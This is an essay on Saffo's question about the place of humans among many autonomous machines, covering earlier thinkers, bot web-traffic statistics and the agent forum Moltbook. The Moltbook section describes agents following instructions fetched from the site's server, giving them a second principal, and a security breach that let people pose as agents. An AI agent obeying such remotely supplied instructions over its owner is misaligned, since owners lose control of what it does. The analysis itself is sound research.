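# The place of humans in a world of many autonomous machines

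## Paul Saffo's question and his case for allies and agents

Autonomous machines are robots and programs that choose their own steps towards a goal. Trading programs, driverless cars and software assistants all fit this description to some degree. Since at least the 1860s, writers have asked what would become of people if machines grew numerous and capable enough to do most of what people do. The question is partly about work and income. It is also about whether people would still control the institutions they live under, and whether they would notice in time when something went wrong.

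The technology forecaster Paul Saffo (2015), in *What Will Be The Place Of Humans In A World*, posed the question in the form used here, asking what place people will have among "an exponentially growing population of autonomous machines". This mattered more to him than whether AI will ever surpass people in general. Exponential growth means multiplying by the same factor in every period, so a thousand machines doubling each year would become about a million in ten years.

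Saffo, then a consulting professor at Stanford University, wrote the essay for Edge.org, a website that asked scientists and writers one question a year. The 2015 question was "What do you think about machines that think?" Nearly 200 people answered it, according to *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* (2015), a notice from MIRI, a research institute that works on the risks of advanced AI.

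Saffo opens his short answer by saying that a world with "robust AIs" terrifies him, and so does a world without them. He does not define "robust", but he contrasts it with the "narrow" AI of the time, meaning systems built for one kind of task, such as flying a jet, controlling rush-hour traffic or screening job applicants. He expected institutions to use improving systems for far more serious work, from firing weapons to formulating policy, long before any superintelligence arrived.

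Saffo also drew on human loneliness, writing that people infer feeling wherever they see a hint of life and want someone to talk to. He had given loneliness more emphasis in an earlier Edge answer, *Discovery (or Creation) of Non-Human Intelligence Cures Humankind's Existential Loneliness* (2009). In 2015 he predicted on this basis that people would give AI systems legal standing. He added that bots, programs that request web pages or post online automatically, already outnumbered human users of the web. The wish for company explains only why people might welcome such machines, and Saffo's case that people need them rests on complexity.

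### The argument in steps

Saffo makes that case in two sentences. Spelled out, it runs as follows.

1. Decades of innovation have produced a world system so complex and fast that people are losing the capacity to comprehend it, let alone manage it.
2. If nobody manages that system, it may fail on a scale that amounts to the collapse of civilisation.
3. A tool extends what its user can do, but the user still has to know what to do with it. The tool is only as good as the user's grasp of the situation.
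4. That grasp is failing, so cleverer tools will not avert the catastrophe.
5. People therefore need machines that act without waiting for human understanding. Since people cannot check every action, those machines also have to be on their side.

The premise about the user's grasp is a reconstruction. Saffo writes only that people need more than "clever new tools" and that "we need allies and agents". His conclusion follows only if something like that premise holds.

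The 2015 essay offers no evidence for its claim about comprehension. Saffo had given a reason in *The Ghost Dances* (Cal Monthly, 2005), where he said that each specialism has become so large that experts have little time to comprehend even neighbouring fields. That is probably true, but it is too weak to support his argument. An airline runs well although no employee understands the engines, the booking system and the weather, because the people who understand each part work together. Saffo's argument holds only if specialists working together fail to understand a system, or understand it too late to act. His phrase "fast-moving" suggests that he had lateness in mind at least as much as difficulty. Whether either failure occurs is an empirical question, and the answer can differ between systems.

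The premise about tools also has a gap, because some tools improve the understanding needed to use them. A sailor who cannot read the sky can read a forecast and still make his own decision. Agents become necessary only where people's understanding lags behind events even with the best instruments, or where nobody has time to look at the instruments. The Dish's *I vs AI* excerpts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's answer to the same Edge question. Dennett thought the real danger was people ceding authority to "clueless machines".

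Saffo had already rejected another way out, making the world simpler or slower, in an Edge answer two years before. *The Coming Fight Between Engineers And Druids* (2013) divides opinion about technology between Druids, who want to slow down and undo the damage of industrialisation, and Engineers, who want to invent their way out of trouble. He called both foolish. He wrote that the past will not come back and that "Engineers cannot build technologies that do not carry hidden trouble."

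That last remark counts against his own remedy. An ally is a technology too, so each one added to cope with complexity increases the machine population, the number of autonomous machines running at one time, and may add to the complexity as well. Suppose one shopper hires a program to haggle with sellers. The shopper has less to follow, but every seller now faces a tireless counterpart and has a reason to get a program too. Ten such agents can form 45 pairs, and a thousand can form 499,500. Most of those pairs will never deal with each other, and an agent that clears up more confusion than it causes is still a gain, so the remedy isn't necessarily self-defeating. But Saffo gives no reason to expect that agents will clear up more confusion than they cause. He describes the problem honestly in the two fears that open his essay, but he doesn't solve it.

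### Tool, agent and ally

Saffo does not define "ally" or "agent", but the argument depends on fairly exact meanings for both. Here, a *tool* is a machine that does only what its user directs, and the user judges the result. An *agent* is a machine that acts on someone's behalf and makes decisions that person does not review one by one. The person or organisation it acts for is its *principal*. An *ally* is an agent that stays on a person's side in situations its instructions do not cover, whether because of shared aims or shared interest.

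A traveller crossing an unfamiliar city with a map chooses every turn, and will notice that the map is out of date on reaching a bridge that is no longer there. A traveller who hires a driver gives an address and leaves the route to the driver, but can't tell a sensible detour from one meant to raise the fare. If a friend is driving and the traveller faints, the friend changes course for the hospital without being told to.

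A hired driver might do the same, out of decency or fear of the consequences, and would count as an ally for that stretch of road. The words describe a relation between a machine and a person, so the same navigation program is a tool while it displays a route and an agent once it steers the car. An ally is loyal but not necessarily skilled, so a devoted friend who drives badly is still an ally, even though riding with them is dangerous.

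The difficulty for Saffo's case is that an agent and an ally behave alike on an ordinary day. They behave differently only when something unforeseen happens, which is when the passenger is least able to supervise. Someone who hires an agent because they can't keep up with events is therefore badly placed to find out whether they have hired an ally. The basis of the loyalty also matters. A driver who shares the passenger's car has an interest in avoiding a crash, whatever he thinks of the passenger, but only while he is in the car.

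In 2015 agents of this kind were mostly specialised programs, but most software agents in 2026 run on language models. A *language model* is an AI system trained on text to produce text. Developers train it to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, adjusting it after its errors, and then train it further to follow requests. The model can only write by itself, so to make it an agent, developers attach a program that treats certain outputs as commands, such as "open this page" or "send this message", carries them out, and returns the results to the model as text. The model then writes its next command, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or something stops it. A person may have set the goal in one sentence and seen none of the steps.

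### The line from Lord Dunsany

Saffo ends by quoting the Irish fantasy writer Lord Dunsany, who he says cautioned that if people "change too much" they "may no longer fit into the scheme of things". He gives no source for the line.

The ending is odd because the sentences just before it are about machines multiplying, while the quotation is about people changing. Saffo's other writing helps connect the two. "First we invent our technologies; then we use them to reinvent ourselves", he wrote in the 2005 essay, and Saffo (2025) repeated it almost word for word, crediting it loosely to the media theorist Marshall McLuhan. On that reading, the warning is about what people do to themselves by living among machines. They hand over tasks, lose the habits and skills that went with them, and may end up suited to no role in the world they have built, even if nobody pushes them out.

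Dunsany did write a similar tale, from 1915, which the Victorian Web reproduces. In it, two animals, one black and one brown, discuss the health of Man, who is "always changing" and has grown sick among his engines and cities. The brown one thinks Man will die out, but the black one, whose family has always fed from the earth behind the plough, insists that "furrow-maker" will recover. The tale ends with Man promising himself one more invention, something to do with petrol, before he goes back to the woods.

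Dunsany's late novel *The Last Revolution* (1951) comes closer to Saffo's subject. SF Encyclopedia's *Dunsany, Lord* describes it as a story of self-reproducing machines that turn against an isolated household, and ties it to Dunsany's "profound distaste" for the Industrial Revolution. According to Langford (2002), in *The Last Revolution by Lord Dunsany (1951)*, an inventor named Pender builds a crab-like robot that plays superb chess, grows jealous of his fiancée, and starts manufacturing more of its kind. The machines besiege the characters in a cottage by the Thames marshes, and even cars and motorcycles join in. Dark Lanterns' *The Awful Vitality of the Machine* (2015) quotes the narrator's greatest worry: "could those things go on reproducing themselves?" Damp weather and an old man throwing water eventually rust the machines, and the people survive without ever regaining control of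 what Pender made.

### Earlier answers, and two from the same year

Langford remarks that the theme was already old by 1951. Samuel Butler, who later wrote the satirical novel *Erewhon*, published *Darwin Among the Machines* under the name Cellarius in June 1863 in *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Butler applied Darwin's *Origin of Species*, then less than four years old, to machinery. He proposed that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for plants and animals, because people keep and improve the useful designs and abandon the rest. This process can produce a successor to humanity without anyone intending it. People would eventually be to machines what "the horse and the dog" are to people.

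Butler thought this might be comfortable. The machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on people to feed them, repair them and build the next generation. In the terms above, they would be allies from shared interest. But he saw that this interest would lapse once machines could reproduce without help, which people want to bring about because machines that build machines are profitable. The letter is half a joke (it claims that meat-eating has made animals happier), and it ends by calling for the destruction of every machine. It still offers a serious test of dependence, which is whether people could still give machines up. If readers reply that this is impossible, Butler says, they have proved that their servitude has already begun.

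The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, and he took Butler's prediction seriously a century later. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) pointed to checkers programs that learned from past games and could beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. His main concern was that even if people could eventually understand any machine, it might finish its task before they did, and their criticism would come too late to matter. He imagined a bottle factory under orders to maximise production, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener concluded that anyone who starts a process too fast to interrupt must first make certain that "the purpose put into the machine" matches what they actually want.

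This is a serious problem for Saffo's case, because the speed that leads people to delegate also keeps them from correcting a badly chosen purpose. Wiener also doubted that anyone could have a servant both brilliant and obedient: "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." His only evidence was the clever Greek slave who must often have managed his Roman master, an example that hardly proves the claim. Nor does an ally have to be subservient; the friend who drives to the hospital is not following an order. But such an ally must have the right aims to begin with, so the difficulty shifts from obedience to aims. In his later book *God & Golem, Inc.*, quoted in The Marginalian (2019), Wiener warned that such help would make supreme demands on human honesty and intelligence, and that the future would be no "comfortable hammock".

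In the same spring, the American psychologist and computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider offered a more hopeful picture in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). He began with the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it, neither of which can reproduce without the other. He had recorded his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think: finding figures, converting them and plotting graphs. He thought a computer could do that work and also help people work out what the question was. People would set the goals, frame hypotheses, judge results and deal with the rare situations no program had provided for. If such partnerships work, machines can enlarge the user's grasp of a situation, and Saffo's premise about tools is much weaker.

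Licklider expected the partnership between people and computers to be temporary. He wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years", and conceded that machines would dominate thinking in the distant future. Citing an Air Force study's estimate that machines alone would do little militarily significant thinking before 1980, he reckoned on about 15 years of use for his symbiosis, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". He had also noticed that in the automated control systems of his day, the remaining operators did whatever engineers had failed to automate, and helped the machine more than it helped them. Saffo also came to see the partnership as temporary in his own field, forecasting. In a 2008 answer on Edge, he predicted that the best forecasters would soon be machines, and described the existing combinations of people and computers as an "intermediate step".

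Two other contributors to the 2015 Edge collection thought that talk of partnership understated the scale of the change. The psychologist Susan Blackmore (2015) argued that digital information evolves much as genes do, because it varies, people copy only some of it, and what they copy spreads. Human designers take part in this process without directing it. She compared the future of humans to the fate of the mitochondrion, a once free-living cell that was absorbed by a larger cell and now supplies it with energy. Both cells gained, but the absorbed cell lost its independence. Blackmore thought people could not insist that the machines look after them, because people want what the machines provide too much to hold out for their independence.

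If she is right, people cannot simply choose to have Saffo's allies, because nobody is in a position to choose what the machines will want. Her case depends heavily on the analogy, though, and selection by people can also produce good companions. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, also in The Dish's excerpts, made that point with dogs, arguing that people kept the upper hand while breeding, over thousands of years, an animal that reads human minds remarkably well. Butler had put people in the dog's place. The disagreement is over who does the selecting and for what.

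The astronomer Martin Rees (2015), in *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*, looked furthest ahead. He argued that chemistry and metabolism limit what a brain can do, while silicon has no such limits, and that machines can leave the Earth, which matters because most of the room to build is in space. He concluded that over billions of years human thought will prove "a brief precursor" to that of machines. This may well be true, but it settles little about the place of people in the next fifty years. Rees allowed that the change might take centuries, and a period that is short compared with the age of the universe could still outlast every existing institution.

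### Four questions for every case

These writers disagree about facts one can look for, namely how far machines have outpaced people in a given setting and what has preserved people's position there. Nine cases supply some evidence: web traffic, the agent network Moltbook, the stock market crash of May 2010, mathematics in 2026, work horses, oil states, personal agents, a proposal to build only tools, and a proposal to give AI systems legal rights. Horses and oil states are comparisons from outside AI that show what happened to workers whom engines replaced and to citizens whose government could live on oil money. For the two proposals, the evidence is what their designs would do. The same four questions apply to each case.

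1. *How many machines were there, or how much did they do?* Saffo speaks of population, but a handful of machines can run a market and a million can sit idle, so numbers and activity need separate counts.
2. *What could people no longer follow?* The answer may be a single decision, the speed of events or the reasons behind a result, and losing one does not mean losing the others.
3. *What did people still do?* Licklider's list gives a starting point: set goals, judge results, step in when something rare goes wrong.
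4. *What kept them in that place?* Butler's answer was that the machines needed them. Law, ownership, skill and the aims of the machines themselves are other candidates, and some of these would last longer than others as machines improve.

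## Web traffic: counting machines against people

After his remark about bots outnumbering people on the web, Saffo forecast that "the same will soon be true in the physical world". He gave no source for either claim. One count he could have used came from Incapsula, a web-security firm that later became part of Imperva. Its software sits between a website and its visitors, and classifies each visit as human or automated using the visitor's network address, the technical details sent by the visitor's program, and how the program behaves.

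Bots made 51 per cent of visits in 2012 and 61.5 per cent in 2013, according to Imperva's *Bot traffic is up to 61.5% of all website traffic* (2013). The share fell to 56 per cent in Imperva's *2014 Bot Traffic Report* (2014), which drew on more than 15 billion visits to 20,000 sites. If every visit counts as a user, Saffo was right by the latest figures available to him but wrong by the end of the year, when Imperva's *2015 Bot Traffic Report* (2015) put bots at 48.5 per cent.

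Imperva attributed the fall mainly to human behaviour. Crawlers, bots that collect content from page after page, visit popular and obscure sites at much the same rate, while people favour the popular ones and send each other links. On sites with at least 100,000 visits a day, the bots' share dropped from 54.3 to 39.7 per cent in a year. Imperva's *Bot Traffic Report 2016* (2016) put bots at 93.3 per cent of visits to sites with ten human visitors a day or fewer. A high bot share on a site with few human visitors does not mean that bots have displaced people, and any overall percentage depends on the mix of sites in the sample.

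The firm's later figures don't form a continuous series with its early ones. Imperva's *2025 Bad Bot Report* (2025) lists human shares for every year from 2015 to 2024, and subtracting them from 100 gives most of the right-hand column below. The last entry comes from the *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026).

| Year | Bots' share in the early reports (%) | Bots' share in the later series (%) |
|---|---|---|
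| 2012 | 51 | |
| 2013 | 61.5 | |
| 2014 | 56 | |
| 2015 | 48.5 | 46 |
| 2016 | 51.8 | 39 |
| 2017 | | 42 |
| 2018 | | 38 |
| 2019 | | 37 |
| 2020 | | 41 |
| 2021 | | 42 |
| 2022 | | 47 |
| 2023 | | 50 |
| 2024 | | 51 |
| 2025 | | 53 |

The columns differ by almost 13 points for 2016, probably because the firm changed its sample or its definitions. The early figures seem to have been forgotten. Help Net Security's *Bots dominate internet activity, account for nearly half of all traffic* described the 2023 figure, 49.6 per cent before rounding, as the highest since Imperva began monitoring in 2013, although the firm had published a figure of 61.5 per cent for that year.

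### Was the growth exponential?

A share can't grow exponentially for long, because it can't exceed 100 per cent. The ratio of bot visits to human visits has no such limit, so it is a fairer test of Saffo's phrase "exponentially growing population". In the later series, that ratio fell from 0.85 in 2015 to a low in 2019, then nearly doubled to 1.13 in 2025. It rose by about a third over the ten years, and even the growth since 2019 was much slower than the phrase suggests.

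Bots may still have multiplied exponentially in absolute terms. Imperva noted in 2015 that both human and bot traffic on its network kept increasing, and the ratio between them can stay steady while both grow fast. The ratio may now be shifting towards bots. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026) summarises data from HUMAN Security, another firm that sells protection against bots, in which automated traffic grew by about 23 per cent during 2025 and human traffic by about 3 per cent. If those two rates held, the ratio of bots to people would double roughly every four years, and bots that started level with people would make up about 85 per cent of traffic after ten years. One year of data is weak evidence for such a forecast, and the table contains several years in which the trend went the other way.

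### Cloudflare's crossover

The claim that bots outnumber people returned to the news on 3 June 2026, when Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, announced that bots had passed people for the first time in the internet's history. Prince had expected this to happen in 2027. Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for more than a fifth of the web. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gave the bots' share as 57.5 per cent of requests for web pages.

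It was almost certainly not the first time. Incapsula had reported a majority of bots in 2012, though it counted visits rather than page requests. Cloudflare's own review of 2025 also found that people made fewer than half of page requests. PPC Land's *AI crawlers now consume 4.2% of web traffic* gives their share as 43.5 per cent, and Search Engine Journal gives it as 47 per cent on 2 December. Rynne Whitnah, an engineer quoted in IBM's *The web's top user?* (2026), called the news "a bit of a shift, but not a seismic one".

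People still made about two thirds of all requests. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots* (2026) tabulates Cloudflare's data and puts bots at 33.2 per cent of all requests in the second quarter of 2026 and 35.5 per cent in the third. Bots make up a smaller share of all requests than of page requests because a browser that opens a page also requests its images, fonts and scripts, while a crawler often takes only the text. The June figures for the two measures imply that people generated about two and a half times as many total requests per page opened as bots did. Some reports confused the two measures, including The Washington Times (2026), which gave the 57 per cent as a share of all internet traffic.

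Agents played only a small part in the crossover, according to Cloudflare's figures, although Prince attributed it to them. Weiss (2026), in *The Great Divergence*, analysed the company's data for the first quarter and found that agents that browse, fill in forms and carry out tasks made up 0.16 per cent of traffic from bots whose identity Cloudflare had verified. Crawlers that collect text to train AI models contributed far more. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, reports that training accounted for 52 per cent of requests from crawlers with a known purpose in June 2026, up from 22 per cent in spring 2025, and that crawlers mixing training with search or other uses accounted for another 36 per cent. AI-related bots of every kind made up only about a third of bot traffic, so crawlers used purely for training were a large share of it but well under half.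 A crawler that follows links by a fixed rule is barely an autonomous machine in Saffo's sense.

The figure for agents is uncertain. In June a program that fetches pages for users of Anthropic's Claude appeared in Cloudflare's table with 10.8 per cent of verified bot requests, up from less than 3.1 per cent in May. TechnologyChecker thought it more likely that Cloudflare had started to recognise the program than that its traffic had jumped. On 24 September the bots' share of all requests rose by about two percentage points in a single day in each of the United States, Germany and Singapore, which also looks like a change of classification. Most of the monthly changes reported in the news are no larger than these shifts.

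The firms that measure bot traffic have a commercial interest in the result. Imperva and HUMAN Security sell defences against bots, Cloudflare sells both defences and ways of charging crawlers, and TechnologyChecker runs its own crawler. These interests don't make their numbers false, but Imperva's may overstate the share of bots, because its customers are sites that expected attacks and bots concentrate on sites with something to steal. Other errors understate the share, since a bot that imitates a browser well enough is counted as a person. Rudy Yang, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told Osmonbekov that no provider can see activity across the entire web. Bots probably make up between a third and three fifths of web traffic, depending on the measure, and their share seems to have been rising since about 2019.

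### Five pages against 5,000

Even a perfect measurement of traffic would not settle whether bots outnumber people, because traffic measures activity rather than population. Prince, quoted by Search Engine Land, said that a person shopping might go to five websites, while an agent doing the same task might go to 5,000. If each site means one page, 100 people each shopping for one camera would load 500 pages themselves, while 100 agents doing it for them would load 500,000.

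| Shoppers who use an agent | Pages opened by people | Pages opened by agents | Bots' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 500 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 of 100 | 495 | 5,000 | 91.0% |
| 10 of 100 | 450 | 50,000 | 99.1% |

If a fraction *p* of shoppers use agents, the bots' share of traffic is 5,000*p* / (5,000*p* + 5(1 − *p*)). This reaches one half when *p* is 1/1,001, so about one shopper in a thousand using an agent gives bots a majority. In every row, 100 people wanted a camera and 100 cameras were sold. Between the last two rows the number of agents grew tenfold, but the bots' share rose by only eight points because it was already above 90 percent. Traffic shares therefore exaggerate the effect of the first few agents and hide later growth in their number.

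The result depends heavily on the figure of 5,000 pages, which was Prince's guess. Sandi Besen, a research engineer quoted by IBM, described a research agent that ran about 20 searches. If each agent opened 20 pages, bots would account for 4 per cent of the traffic when one shopper in a hundred used an agent and 31 per cent when one in ten did. The tiny share of agent traffic in Cloudflare's figures suggests that few people were sending agents shopping in early 2026, that the agents opened far fewer than 5,000 pages, or that many of them were mistaken for people.

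Counts of individual bots are rare. In 2016 Imperva tracked 504 "good" bots, the kind that legitimate companies run, and the busiest 45 produced 84 per cent of all good-bot traffic. This figure counts programs, and one program can run as thousands of copies. For malicious bots, Weiss mentions a network of between one and four million hijacked Android television devices. Both figures are far smaller than the billions of people who use the web. Saffo's claim about the web was roughly true of visits when he made it, but nobody has shown that it is true of the number of machines.

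### Robots

Physical machines are easier to count, and Saffo's "soon" has not come true for them so far. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, counted 5 million industrial robots at work in 2025, 9 per cent more than the year before (IFR, 2026). With about 8.2 billion people alive, that is one robot for every 1,640 people. If the number of robots kept growing at that rate, it would double about every eight years and match today's human population in about 86 years.

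The federation defines an industrial robot as a reprogrammable arm or similar device that moves along at least three axes. Many such arms repeat one programmed movement all day without making any decisions, so 5 million overstates the number of autonomous machines in factories. The figure also leaves out driverless cars, drones and household vacuum cleaners. Sales of professional service robots are growing faster, rising 24 per cent to almost 250,000 in 2025, including 117,000 for transport and logistics, but adding them hardly changes the comparison with people. Saffo could be right about the physical world only if "autonomous" were defined broadly enough to include thermostats and other gadgets, which would make the word meaningless.

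### Who is at the other end

Bots have made it harder to tell who is visiting a website and why. Imperva gives the example of bots that constantly check prices or availability, which creates signs of demand where there are no customers. Osmonbekov adds that browsers controlled by agents can inflate the figures for time spent and pages viewed that site owners use to judge what readers like. Machines that were supposed to help have caused a modest version of the loss of comprehension that Saffo feared.

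For two decades the usual defence against bots was the CAPTCHA, a puzzle such as reading distorted letters that people could solve but programs could not. In 2014 Imperva reported Google's finding that software could solve some CAPTCHAs with about 90 per cent accuracy, and by 2025 Imperva judged that AI had made many of them ineffective. CAPTCHAs are still the most common defence. In September 2026 TechnologyChecker found anti-bot products on 5.7 million of 29.9 million live sites, and 3.6 million of the protected sites used reCAPTCHA, Google's version.

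A more ambitious remedy is proof of personhood, which is evidence that an account belongs to a real person, ideally one with no other account on the same site. A trusted issuer checks the person once, for example against an identity document, and gives them a digital credential. With suitable cryptography, the person can later show that the credential is valid without revealing who they are.

Sysdesign-wiki's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) summarises Cloudflare's argument that a system for limiting visitors can be any two of decentralised, anonymous and accountable, but not all three. The open web is decentralised and anonymous, so a visitor whom a site blocks can return under a new identity. Sites could demand names, which would end anonymity, or rely on a few large issuers to vouch for visitors, which would let those issuers control who may use the web. Cloudflare's test for a design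 is whether anyone can still build a device or browser and get online with it. A design would fail if only certain manufacturers' devices could be used to vouch for their users.

A proof of personhood also could not show whether a person or that person's agent is using a page, because people can give their credentials to their software. It could still stop one operator from posing as a million people, which matters for votes, reviews and public debate. Cloudflare concluded that "there are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans", and that sites should judge visitors by their behaviour. That makes sense for a shop, which loses nothing by selling to an agent acting for a real customer, but it is less reassuring for a newspaper or a forum that exists so that people can read one another.

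### Readers who no longer come

Thubron (2026) pointed out in *Bots have officially overtaken humans on the internet* that Cloudflare counts requests, and that people still account for most of the time spent watching videos, scrolling, posting and shopping. People also make most of the purchases. In HUMAN Security's data for 2025, 77 per cent of agent activity took place on product and search pages, and completing a purchase was the least common activity listed. Yang thought agents that buy for people could not take a full part in online trade until somebody settled how they pay and who is liable for their mistakes.

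Advertising has been the strongest protection for people's place on the web, because it funds much of the content and advertisers want human attention. The Washington Times quoted Prince as saying, "Bots don't click on ads." As long as that holds, a site with a million bot visits and no human readers earns nothing from advertising, so its owner has a strong reason to keep serving people.

But this works only if people visit, and fewer now do. Weiss and colleagues reported that human traffic had fallen by as much as 40 per cent in under a year in some of the most heavily crawled categories of site. This figure is the worst case, and it comes from a company that sells a remedy. A Pew Research Center analysis, cited by Thubron, supports the general trend. It found that Google users were almost 50 per cent less likely to click an ordinary search result when an AI-written summary appeared above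 it. Readers stay away because an AI system has read the page for them and given them a good enough answer, not because of the crawling itself.

Cloudflare measures how many pages a company's crawlers read for each visitor the company sends back. In the third quarter of 2026, TechnologyChecker put that number at about 5 for Google, 309 for OpenAI, 988 for Anthropic and 1,083 for the search company Perplexity. The ratios vary widely over time (Anthropic's was 5,143 one quarter earlier), so the ranking means little, but the gap between Google and the AI companies is too wide to be an accident of measurement. Writers and publishers lose the most. Readers still get their answers, but they could lose them if the sites that supply the information run out of money.

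### Charging the crawlers

If machines replace readers, publishers can try to charge for machine access. Site owners have long used a text file called robots.txt to list what crawlers may fetch, but compliance is voluntary. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has blocked AI training crawlers by default on sites new to its network. It also introduced "pay per crawl", which lets sites charge crawlers for access. In 2026, it opened a waiting list for a broader service that lets owners charge for any page or dataset.

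Websites are refusing crawlers much more often. TechnologyChecker found that errors in the category that includes "forbidden" and "payment required" rose from 14 to 37 per cent of crawler requests between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. The category also includes missing pages, but broken links alone are unlikely to explain the increase. Weiss and colleagues count more than 50 licensing agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023, but concede that licensing is unlikely to fully replace the lost income from visitors and advertising.

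Publishers have bargaining power because AI companies need fresh human writing, and publishers can withhold it. Butler pictured a similar dependence, in which machines look after the people who maintain them. But publishers can't withhold what crawlers have already copied, and a publisher whose work others can replace has little to bargain with. A newspaper that lives on licence fees also has a reason to write what AI companies will buy, which may not be what its readers want.

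Google is the hardest case, because it uses the same crawler for its search engine and its AI products. According to Weiss and colleagues, it supplies about 88 per cent of the visitors who reach sites by referral, so a publisher that blocks the crawler loses most of those readers. Weiss found that among Cloudflare customers using its tools to control AI crawlers, nearly seven times as many sites blocked crawlers such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's as blocked Google's. In January 2026 Britain's competition authority began consulting on, among other things, whether Google should have to split its crawler in two. Cloudflare and several British publishers want the authority to require the split, which would let a site refuse Google's AI products and still appear in its search results.

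## Moltbook: a network of software agents

Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, is a forum that looks like Reddit, with topic-based communities and votes that move contributions up or down. Its rules allow only AI agents to post, comment and vote, while people may only watch. Because every member has an account, its members are easier to count than the machines behind web traffic, where crawlers, agents and people all arrive as requests for pages. Within days there were posts debating machine consciousness and a religion about crustaceans. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) quotes Elon Musk as calling Moltbook "the very early stages of the singularity", the supposed point at which machines permanently surpass people.

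### How an agent joins and what makes it post

The typical member runs on OpenClaw, a free program that turns a language model into an agent. OpenClaw runs continuously on the owner's computer and carries out tasks there. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how such an agent joins Moltbook. The owner installs a "skill", a text file of instructions. Registration takes a single automated request, and the owner then confirms the agent by email and with a post on X.

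The skill also includes an instruction to add Moltbook to the agent's "heartbeat", a scheduler that by default wakes the agent every 30 minutes to work through a checklist, though Li gives the usual interval as four hours or more. At each visit the agent fetches a current list of steps from Moltbook's server and follows it, checking the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. The agent earns nothing by taking part. According to the instructions, communities need participation and the agent should "be the friend who shows up".

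An owner therefore decides that an agent will join and can give it a personality, but whoever edits the file on the server strongly influences what the agent does on the site. In practice, each agent has two principals, its owner and the site. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived copies of the instruction files with activity on the site. Limits on how often agents could post took effect immediately. Advice to upvote good posts had almost no effect until the operators made upvoting a step in the checklist. When the operators redesigned the checklist in early March, the number of posts per day halved.

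The founder said publicly that AI had written all of Moltbook's code. Meta bought the site in March 2026, according to a Reuters report that Zerhoudi and colleagues cite.

### Registered agents and active ones

Moltbook advertised 1.5 million registered agents in its first week. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, a security company's account of how it got into the site's database, only about 17,000 people owned them, or one owner for every 88 agents. The average says little about a typical owner, because anyone could register agents by the thousand with a simple script. By the middle of February the total had reached about 2.6 million, according to Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*

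Far fewer ever wrote anything. Several research groups have copied the site's public record, each up to a different date. Zerhoudi and colleagues' copy ends in March. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026), a study of the communities' language, uses data up to May. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) uses data up to June, and *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) uses data up to the end of July.

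| Record ends (2026) | Agents in the record | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 120,852 | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
| 6 May | 179,062 | *Attraction, Not Adaptation* |
| 15 June | 181,585 | Lai and colleagues |
| 31 July | 183,565 | Di Ciocco and colleagues |

Some copies are more complete than others, so small differences between them mean little, but the record gained about 1,000 agents a day between March and May and only about 50 a day after that. The July figure is about 7 per cent of the 2.6 million registered in February. The totals also can't fall when agents leave, and most did leave. Of the agents that had posted or commented at least five times by 9 March, 92.7 per cent had done nothing in the last two days of the record. An agent that posts once a week would usually fail that test, but Di Ciocco and colleagues found the same pattern over six months. Saffo's exponential growth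 lasted a few weeks on Moltbook. Activity peaked in the second week, after which comments settled at a lower level and posts kept falling.

### How much did people start?

Wiz also found that people could post as agents. The site could not check whether an "agent" was an AI system or a person with a script, and for a time any visitor could rewrite any post. Gal Nagli of Wiz, quoted by Fortune (2026), described the network as "largely humans operating fleets of bots".

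Li tried to measure human involvement from the timing of each agent's posts. An agent left to its heartbeat should post at even intervals, while one whose owner often intervenes should post erratically. For each agent with at least five posts in the first two weeks, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap, so that a perfectly regular agent scores 0. Of 9,838 agents, 15.3 per cent scored below 0.5, which Li took as a sign of autonomy, and 54.8 per cent scored above 1, which Li took as a sign of human influence. The remaining 29.9 per cent were unclear.

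The estimate of human influence is probably too high, because a script that works in bursts can look as irregular as a person. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active agents still running in March and found irregular timing in 99 of them, although many acted more than once a minute. The busiest had taken 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which is too fast for an owner to have been prompting it by hand.

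Li's check on the method doesn't help much either. After the security breach the site went offline for 44 hours, and owners had to log their agents in again. Li writes in one place that the erratic agents came back first, and in another that the regular ones did.

The evidence about the most famous posts is better. Li traced six themes that had made news, including consciousness, the crustacean religion and manifestos against humanity, and found that none began with an agent that posted regularly. The habit of writing about "my human" came from the site's instruction file, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. Li also cites Harlan Stewart of MIRI, who traced several widely shared screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist. Stewart's evidence doesn't depend on timing. People seem to have started much of what made Moltbook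 famous, but nobody knows how much of the ordinary posting they started. As Saffo expected, some spectators inferred that the agents had feelings, but the posts they were reading were jokes and advertisements by people.

### Did the agents answer one another?

The agents on Moltbook mostly did not converse with each other. Zerhoudi and colleagues analysed 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the network's first 40 days. About 60 per cent of posts received no comment. When a post did get comments, the first typically arrived within 55 seconds, but in 85.6 per cent of those threads no comment received a reply, and 91.4 per cent of authors never commented under their own post.

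An agent that received a comment from another went on to comment on that agent's posts in only 3.3 per cent of cases. The comparable rate was 22 per cent for mutual following on Twitter and 30 to 60 per cent in other human communities. Agents used only about one in 12,700 of the possible links from one agent to another.

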